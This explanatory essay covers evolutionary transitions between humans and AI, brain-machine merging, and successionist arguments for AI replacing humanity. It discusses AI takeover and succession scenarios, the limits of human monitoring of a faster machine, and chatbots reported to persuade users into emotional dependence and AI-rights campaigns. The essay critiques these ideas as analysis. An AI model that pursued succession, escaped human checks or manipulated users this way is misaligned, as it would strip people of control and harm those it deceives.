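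Selection on pairs can thus overcome one partner's advantage over the other. But the researchers moved every sample, so the bacteria never reproduced together without help. The evidence that a partnership could outlast its scaffold comes from mathematical models. In these models, the partners evolved interactions that kept offspring communities similar to their parent communities after the scaffold was gone.

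Rainey thinks devices would work best if children inherited the contents from only one parent, as they do with mitochondria. Getting mitochondria from one parent prevents two sets from competing inside the child and harming it. He worries more that a government or religious group could edit the devices' contents, inserting algorithms that steer each new generation towards that group's goals.

### Selection between groups that use AI

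In 2025 Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, described a transition that would not need personal devices. In a passage reproduced in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), they imagine a single AI system spread across society that advises people and coordinates what they do. The system doesn't replicate, but it learns from people and shapes them in turn. Bownds summarises the expected result as a shift from competition between cultures to competition between combinations of a culture and its AI.

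The AI would then serve as the scaffold, as the wells did for the bacteria, by tying the fortunes of a group's members together so that selection could favour one group over another. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists AI's influence on whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they have access to, along with people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

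These are signs of dependence and influence, but selection between groups requires more. Groups must differ, so if a single AI served the whole world, there would be nothing to select between. They must also stay distinct. If one country's AI ran hospitals better and every other country bought it, the system would have spread, but no group would have reproduced.

Hochberg says such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier ones involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the wholes, but stability is a poor reason for their parts to welcome a transition. A body is more stable than a loose collection of cells partly because it can kill the cells it doesn't need. Rainey and Hochberg recognise this problem and, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*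 (2025), want people to steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency.

### Three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes by what reproduces. "Autogenic" means that one partner originated inside the other's lineage, as AI did in human society.

| Route | Do human–AI combinations reproduce? | Does a new individual result? |
|---|---|---|
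| AI persists through updates but doesn't reproduce | No | No, though AI may create conditions that favour one |
| AI lineages reproduce and evolve by themselves | Yes, if people and AI lineages become reliably paired | Possibly, much as the complex cell arose |
| Children inherit AI that their parents' use has shaped | Yes | Yes, and this is the clearest case |

Current language models fit the first route. A company retrains a chatbot and keeps the improvements, so the system changes without having offspring. Millions of unrelated people use the same chatbot. When two users have a child, no new chatbot is produced, and the child has no special tie to the one the parents used.

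AI models arguably do reproduce, since companies make many copies of them. The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* draws on a distinction by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can copy itself without help. A scaffolded reproducer relies on machinery outside itself, as a virus relies on the cell it infects. AI models look like scaffolded reproducers, which moves them some way towards the second route, but copying a model doesn't copy a combination of a model and a person.

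Rainey also allows for a boundary case in the first route, where an AI system's survival becomes tied to human reproduction. For example, a religious community might require its members to find partners through its own AI system, which it maintains with donations from the resulting families. The system would never reproduce, but it would last only as long as those families kept having children, and members would need it to find someone to have children with.

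### Partners, rivals and firms

The second route could lead to a partnership, which Rainey likens to symbiosis, but he warns that AI lineages may develop interests that conflict with those of humans. One of his examples from biology is a tumour that spreads from dog to dog. Its cells descend from a dog's own tissue, but they escaped the body's controls and now evolve as a separate lineage at the expense of dogs. AI lineages that originated in human society could likewise evolve at the expense of humans.

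Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear an outcome closer to succession than to absorption. Their paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, concerns "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, warns in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that another transition could follow, in which such AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". People need not be part of any larger unit in that scenario.

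The distinction affects which precautions would work. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans control AI's reproduction. If that succeeded, it would block the second route but not the third, because parents who copy a device for their child already control how it reproduces. A central authority that managed the copying could even provide the scaffold.

Firms may be the most likely place for a transition to begin. They vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if it held a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. A successful chain of clinics that ran on such a system could copy it to a new town and recruit local staff. The new clinic would resemble the old one far more closely than if its managers had started from a manual. Clinics whose systems copied well would spread, and they would keep the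 staff who followed the system's instructions. Schönfeldt, a student in Vienna whom Rainey thanks for ideas about firms, says a transition would also require that the partners be bound to each other and that greater dependence on each other bring an advantage.

Such clinics would meet the first condition for absorption but not the second, since doctors can resign and have children independently of the firm. Patients and staff could still lose much of their influence. Selection would act on the firm's success, which may have little to do with whether its doctors flourish.

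### Which partner would be in charge

Rainey warns that having created AI would not protect humans if selection came to act on humans and AI as a unit. Selection would favour whichever part best coordinated reproduction, development and the flow of information. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes a similar division of roles, in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the centre for information. Even an essential role might not last, since one organism has lost its mitochondria.

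In late 2026, people still have far more control over how AI is made than AI has over human reproduction. Companies decide what goes into a model and when to retire it, while people can have children without a model's approval. A shift in this balance would be better evidence of absorption than a rise in the number of users. This could happen if, for example, governments let AI systems decide who could have fertility treatment while other AI systems designed their own successors.

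### Objections from time, switching and culture

The bacterial experiment completed 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations take about 1,000 years. Genetic dependence would take longer still. *Pan-Evo* considers whether selection could remove brain functions that AI had taken over, since large brains use a lot of energy and make birth riskier. It points out that the relevant gene variants are usually rare and recessive, so selection might need thousands of generations to change their frequency much. For example, if a recessive variant makes up 1% of all copies of a gene, and people with two copies have 10% more children, the variant needs about 1,000 generations, or 30,000 years, to reach 50%.

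This objection is very strong against a transition that works through human genes, but weaker against one that works through firms, because firms could produce daughter firms every few months. If the objection is right, people would also have plenty of time to repeal a law like the one Rainey imagines.

People also switch between AI systems and share them. If one user in five moves each year to whichever system is popular, only about one in 800 will still have the inherited system after 30 years. Children would then resemble their parents in their genes but hardly at all in the AI they use. A personal record could outlast a model, because users might carry decades of notes, preferences and conversations from one model to the next and leave them to their children. Such a record would qualify under Rainey's third route, which requires that children reliably inherit something their parents'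 use has shaped.

But the third route may include too much. Children reliably acquire their parents' language, languages vary, and speaking the right one affects a person's success. If these conditions are enough, humans and their languages became a new individual long ago. In a draft of the 2026 paper, Rainey answers that language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of humans. The same reasoning would exclude an AI device that spreads only from parent to child, because it would have no separate interests either. Rainey answers a similar objection about hammers by saying that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond at once. This makes it plausible that people and AI would adapt to each other faster, but faster adaptation alone doesn't create a new individual.

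Culture may also produce the same effects without one. In Spalding's (2025) article *Humans Are In The Middle Of "A Great Evolutionary Transition"*, the researchers Tim Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture now solves problems long before genes can. For instance, about one in three births in the United States is by caesarean section, which can save mothers and babies who would once have died, without any genetic change. Waring expects that, in the very long run, people will become parts of cultural groups that work like ant colonies. Rainey's point about daughter societies counts against this, but culture can still change how people live without turning groups into organisms.

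*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates a population in which some people ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while others let AI produce nearly everything. Heavy use spreads when selection acts on individuals, even though it reduces the variety of ideas more. Lighter use can spread when selection acts between groups, because groups need variety to find new solutions, but only if the boundaries between groups are strong. The people in the model never merge with AI, yet selection still determines how much they rely on it. The need for strong boundaries is also a difficulty for Rainey and Hochberg, since the same few chatbots are popular in many countries.

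These objections make a complete transition unlikely within the next few centuries. Rainey has also become more cautious. In 2023 he wrote that a transition between humans and AI was "imminently realizable", but in 2026 he calls the analysis speculative. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the later paper sets out how to recognise a transition but doesn't predict one.

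### Brain implants in 2026

When futurists such as Kurzweil write about merging with machines, they usually mean joining one person's mind to a computer. This differs from an evolutionary transition because children don't inherit a parent's brain implant. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual, on which selection acts, from a cognitive individual, which thinks as one system. A combination of human and AI could be one kind of individual without being the other.

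Shi describes five levels of integration, from using a tool for a single task to sharing the representations a person thinks with. A navigation app can become indispensable and still be external, because it doesn't take part in how its user remembers or judges. Nobody has shown that any present system reaches the fifth level, where a person's memory of an event would change the machine's record, the record would change what the person later remembered, and both would guide many kinds of thought.

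The best-known implants come from Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk believes humans and machines will become one. Neuralink's device currently only records activity in the parts of the brain that control movement, which software turns into commands for a computer, phone or robotic arm. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies by then and that the device was still experimental.

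According to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants sent information through the implant at 8 to 10 bits per second, about the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and some typed up to 40 words a minute. This is an enormous gain for someone who is paralysed, and one participant uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day. For everyone else, it would offer little that a mouse and keyboard don't. On Shi's scale, it is also less of a merger than one might expect from brain surgery, because it mainly carries commands out of the brain. An AI system that kept someone's diary and helped them interpret their past could be more closely involved in their thinking without an implant.

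### Whether merging preserves human influence

Future implants may do far more, and some people hope that merging with AI will let humans keep their influence as it improves. They argue that power can't pass from people to machines if people are part of the most capable systems. But influence could still pass from the human part of a merged person to the machine part. If growth is exponential, as Kurzweil assumes, the brain would eventually contribute only a tiny fraction of the thinking.

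A small contribution doesn't by itself mean a loss of control. A ship's captain supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship but still decides where it goes. To test who decides in a person merged with a machine, one could imagine the brain's goals changing while the machine's stayed the same. If the person's behaviour changed to match, the brain would be in charge, however little of the work it did.

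Suppose the machine part proposes 1,000 actions a day, the brain would disagree with 100 of them, and it has time to consider only 50. If the brain checks 50 at random, it will catch about five of the 100 disagreements. If the machine part serves the brain's goals well, it can leave the 50 most important choices to the brain. Human influence then survives, but only because the machine part is aligned. A separate assistant that was equally aligned would protect that influence almost as well, so merging would add little except faster communication.

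Merging makes matters worse if the machine part isn't aligned. A system that can write to the brain could change what a person wants instead of doing what they want, and they might never notice a conflict. Undoing the merger could also be very hard, because removing the system might require surgery and leave the person without some of their memories or skills.

Competition would push even a well-designed merger to leave more decisions to the machine part. If the machine part takes a millisecond per step and waits half a second for the brain after every 100 steps, it takes six times as long as one that never waits. Merged people who let the machine part decide more would therefore tend to win contracts from those who didn't. Laws could require the brain's consent for important decisions, but the same laws could also protect people who had not merged.

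In favour of the merger argument, a merged person would presumably still be a citizen who could vote and own property, so power would pass to someone with legal rights and some human interests. *Instrumental succession* argues that the merger has already begun, because language models consist of patterns from human thought, and warns that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms. But a human origin doesn't give the machine part human interests, just as genes of bacterial origin in the nucleus don't serve the interests of the mitochondria.

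People uploaded as software, like the ems Hanson describes, could run at machine speed and make their own decisions without waiting for neurons. Human goals might therefore keep more influence than they would in a brain paired with a much faster machine. But anyone with access to the software could copy and edit it. If employers paid for the copies that worked hardest and complained least, those copies would multiply, and after enough rounds of editing they might share little with the original person.

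## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Some people, called "successionists", would welcome machines as humanity's heirs even if the machines had little in common with humans, and in some cases even if no humans survived.

Arguments about succession often conflate three claims: that it will happen, that nobody can prevent it, and that it would be good. Thousands of people will die on the roads next year, though governments could prevent many of those deaths. Nobody can stop the Sun from eventually making the Earth uninhabitable, but that doesn't make it good. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying both that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. The second claim needs a separate argument, because people may be able to influence how and when succession happens even if they can't prevent it, just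 as a doctor who can't save a patient can still influence how and when the patient dies.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
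2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented.

The lack of a world government makes prevention difficult but not impossible, since countries can prevent one particular thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a much harder case, because a country that gave it up would lose far more than one that replaced the chemicals in its refrigerators.

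Intelligence doesn't reliably bring power among people either. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* points out that clever people don't band together against everyone else, because they have little in common besides being clever. AI systems might not either. But humans gained power over every less intelligent species without acting as one group, so Sutton's fourth step is plausible if machines become far more intelligent than people.

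Even if all four steps are right, they don't establish when succession will happen or what the successors will be like. Sutton accepts this, telling Patel that some possible outcomes are good and others bad.

He has also argued that people have no control to lose, and this claim is the title of Faggella's podcast episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. In the interview with Patel, he says that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons and little over their own governments. That is true of most individuals, but other humans do control the weapons, so it shows that control is very unequal, not that humanity lacks it. People have also occasionally set a goal for the whole species and reached it, as when they eradicated smallpox.

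People without influence still have reason to care who rules them. Patel gives the example of Russia before the revolution, where someone who thought the tsar was ruling badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind before supporting them.

Sutton adds that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the advice not to resist, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

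### Machines as children

Successionists use the comparison with children to argue that succession would be good. Sutton says people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Sutton also asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

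Few parents would, but they do restrain small children, and courts restrain dangerous adults. Patel accepts that parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career, but thinks they should teach it to be honest and to refuse to do harm. He suggests the same aim for AI. Children also usually inherit when their parents have grown old, not by pushing them aside. The comparison is a good reason to treat conscious machines decently and raise them carefully, but it supports succession only if the machines turn out well and are willing to wait.

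The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI systems are literally our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as humour, friendship and a liking for music and law, which those systems will pass on to the ones they help build. Hanson considers hostility to AI an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts to support even very strange descendants.

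This definition of descent is too broad to settle who should inherit. A stranger who learned everything from your books would count as your descendant, but you could still leave your house to your daughter. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what people should want, since it would favour having as many surviving children as possible. And Hanson expects AI to spread into a vast range of possible minds, which makes it less certain that the human tendencies would last.

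Hanson also compares humans and AI with people on Earth and future people in space. He argues that both groups would descend from us, so it would be odd to ban space travel now because settlers might one day outnumber those who stayed behind. That is a good argument against hostility to settlers in general, but if one kind of settler were likely to come back and kill everyone on Earth, it would be reasonable to send another kind.

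### All descendants come to differ

Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* presents Hanson's better argument, which doesn't depend on what counts as a descendant. He makes three assumptions:

- Human cultures can vary enormously.
- They have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
- Technology and the economy will change more than 50 times as fast within about a century.

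If culture changed 50 times faster than it does today, 20 years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People would live to see human successors with more power than they had and very different values. Hanson asks why machine successors like these would be unacceptable if human ones are acceptable.

One answer is that humans can't change as much as machines can. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange in which an opponent tells Hanson that biology may anchor a few core human values, such as experiencing happiness, while an AI could value anything. Hanson replies that anthropology shows how far human values can vary. But even the strangest known cultures consisted of people who felt pain and hunger and had grown up in someone's care. Machines need not share any of this, so it is reasonable to expect them to vary more.

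Carlsmith has a stronger reply, because it works even if Hanson is right about human values. If our human descendants would build a world that we would find worthless even after careful reflection, that would be a reason to worry about them as well as machines. If a human future is worth 20 points instead of 100, replacing it with a machine future worth 5 is a smaller loss than people feared, but still a loss.

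Hanson could answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of the process that gave them their values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of our values after reflection, as Aristotle might if someone convinced him that slavery was wrong. Hanson can't easily use this test, because he thinks values change mostly for reasons other than reflection.

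### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, bases his case for replacement on the value of consciousness rather than on descent. He organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 about a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. By consciousness he means the capacity for experience and moral value, which may be the rarest thing in the universe. He asks why people shouldn't let AI replace them if it could carry consciousness much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine.

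The argument implies that an AI would be a worthy successor to humans only if it were conscious and could spread or enrich conscious life more than humans could. The astronomer Martin Rees seems to hold a similar conditional view, judging by the title of another podcast episode, Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

Faggella's argument is the best case for succession because it starts from something almost everyone values. Its weak step is the inference that a being with greater value than us has a right to take our place. *Superhuman Moral Standing* reports that most philosophers think nothing matters more than a human being, and asks whether some future being could. Even if one could, it wouldn't follow that humans should disappear. Most people think a human matters more than a dog, but they don't conclude that dogs should die out to make room for more humans.

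A more modest proposal is to let AI make decisions for humans without replacing them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI could become wiser, kinder and faster than any human government. He would hand over most high-stakes decisions only after AI systems had no hidden aims, were good at moral philosophy, kept stable preferences but changed their values for good reasons, and had a record of good decisions on less important matters. He guesses that a future nobody steers by moral reflection would be less than 1% as valuable as the best one.

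Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about disenfranchisement by suggesting that conscious machines should have political rights, so that power would pass to them through ordinary voting. If ten billion humans shared a state with a trillion such machines, humans would have about 1% of the votes. A liberal could find it hard to object, since every voter would count equally. But machines are easy to copy, so whoever owned the computers could make enough copies to form a majority.

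### Whether the successors would be worthy

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes what a machine civilisation might lack. If all advanced information processing produces consciousness, any machine able to replace us will be conscious, but consciousness may occur in only a small subset of useful designs. Machines might also lack individuality, since many copies of one model could work more like a hive than a nation. Almost any goal would lead a machine to study physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a machine ruthlessly optimised for one task might have no use for it.

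Alexander thinks a successor he could accept won't appear by default. This seems right, because the pressures on AI development have little to do with Faggella's criteria. Customers pay for correct or cheap answers, and the simulated market that charged agents for each token selected for short, wrong answers. If an unconscious system did a job more cheaply than a conscious one, competition would favour the unconscious system.

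Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then write as if they had shown that the likely form is good. He also warns against mistaking persuasion for moral progress. Some chatbots already convince users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. A machine's ability to argue brilliantly for its own worth would therefore be little evidence that it was conscious or good.

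The case for waiting to build advanced AI is strong, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines and extinction is permanent. *Varieties of Doom* argues that waiting could be worse than building it. The essay assumes that a 30-year pause in AI would carry a 15% risk of a nuclear war that permanently ended industrial civilisation. It also assumes that building advanced AI would carry a 10% risk of a humanlike successor species that killed everyone, which it calls an atrocity, but then created a future 70% as valuable as a human one. On these numbers, the pause loses about 15% of the future's expected value and building AI loses 3%.

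However, AI would still be the better option even if the machine successors' future were worth nothing, because the loss would then be 10%. The result therefore depends on the guessed risks rather than on the value of that future. The comparison also assumes that building AI adds no risk of nuclear war, although a race between nuclear powers to build it could start one.

### Partiality and consent

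Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people may resist a superior species without being bigots. He gives the example of a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but hardly anyone would think it wrong to stop them. Alexander explains this by the rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force.

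A neutral observer would also side with humans against the murderous aliens, so the case doesn't show whether people may favour their own kind. To test that, suppose peaceful aliens ask people to stop having children to make room for more aliens, who would enjoy the Earth more than our children would. People could surely refuse, just as parents may spend their savings on their own child when another child would benefit more. One reason, according to Vox, is that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans.

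This kind of partiality has limits. Parents may favour their own child, but not by stealing from the neighbours' children. People may decline to create a machine successor, since a being that never exists has no complaint, but if conscious machines already exist, partiality doesn't justify tormenting or enslaving them. Hanson relies on partiality when he asks people to support AI because it descends from them, so he can't object to partiality as such.

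Consent is a separate problem. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could bring about replacement only by force or trickery. How much agreement they would need depends on what people would lose. A majority may change who governs, but it can't consent to other people's deaths for them. Kulveit adds that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. This argument is weaker, because many of those ancestors would also have opposed religious freedom or votes for women.

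### Three possible futures

The disagreement becomes clearer when we apply these views to particular futures:

| What matters | Humans die out childless by choice while conscious machines flourish | Humans live well in a small protected territory | Unconscious machines fill the galaxy after humans die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience, whoever has it | Possibly a great gain | A gain if the machines elsewhere are conscious | Almost total loss |
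| Survival of one's own kind | Grave loss | Small loss | Grave loss |
| Consent | Acceptable if the choices were free | Acceptable if people agreed | Depends on how humans died out |
| Passing on human culture | No loss if machines continue it | No loss | No loss if machines continue it |

If humans died out by choosing to have few children, nobody would be killed, everyone would live a full life, and the decline would be slow. At one child per woman, roughly the rate *Varieties of Doom* gives for China, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, to disappear, which would leave people plenty of time to change their minds.

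Millions of people can each decide not to have a child without any of them choosing extinction. Some of those choices might not be free, because people might want a family they can't afford, or prefer an AI companion that a company designed to keep them paying. If all the choices were free, this future would wrong nobody, but something would still be lost. Someone who loves human life in particular can mourn its end without thinking that machines are worth less, just as people mourn a language even when its last speakers' grandchildren are doing well in another one.

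The protected territory is relative disempowerment on the largest scale. People who kept only the solar system would lose nothing compared with what they have now, but almost everything compared with what they might have had, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal of this kind, in which present human values govern nearby space and AI uses distant space to create as much value as possible.

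Such a deal looks attractive, because people who care about their families and people who care about the total amount of happiness could both get most of what they want. But it would be hard to enforce. If the machines could take the territory back whenever they liked, they would dominate people in Pettit's sense. The deal would be much safer if people made it while the machines still needed them and kept some means of defending it.

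A galaxy of unconscious machines would be a disaster on nearly every view except the one that only passing on culture matters. This counts against that view, because an unconscious machine could preserve every human song and play it forever with nobody to hear it. Sutton's position is less clear. Landymore reports him saying that humans may one day no longer be "the most interesting part" of the universe, but without consciousness there would be nobody to find any part of it interesting.

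The unconscious machines might look just like the conscious ones from the outside. They could build the same cities and write the same poems about being happy. Someone who followed Faggella's argument could therefore bring about the worst of the three futures while believing it was the best.

### How far successionist ideas have spread

No reliable count of successionists exists. Vox reports that Faggella's symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI, and concludes that the view is not fringe. However, the event was by invitation, and attending didn't imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool, though Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. Some attendees wanted to improve humans, not replace them. In Landymore's article, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier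 describes the believers as few but in very influential positions.

Some of the evidence for their influence is indirect, because an investor can want faster progress without wanting humans to disappear. Vox lists well-known investors who have praised effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible and whose founder claims no particular loyalty to biological life. The clearest case of a powerful supporter is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At a party in 2015, he reportedly called digital life a desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of favouring his own species.

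Kulveit explains why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect and extinction a frightening one, and both clash with the belief that technology makes life better. Successionism removes all these tensions at once, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes on the winning side and look forward to a good future. It can build on ideas that people already accept, such as guilt about the environment or the extension of moral concern to new groups. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may spread it further.

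This account is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, and Kulveit argues against successionism separately. One reader objects that much the same analysis could apply to the AI safety movement, which also casts its members as heroes. Kulveit partly agrees and says he has notes on that movement too. He regards successionism as one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. AI developers can instead tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

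Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to AI development. But a survey that found more successionists in AI companies than elsewhere wouldn't confirm his explanation, because people who already held the view might be more likely to apply for jobs there. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people before they joined and again a few years later. Even if their views changed, his explanation could still be wrong, because working on AI might have taught them something true about it.
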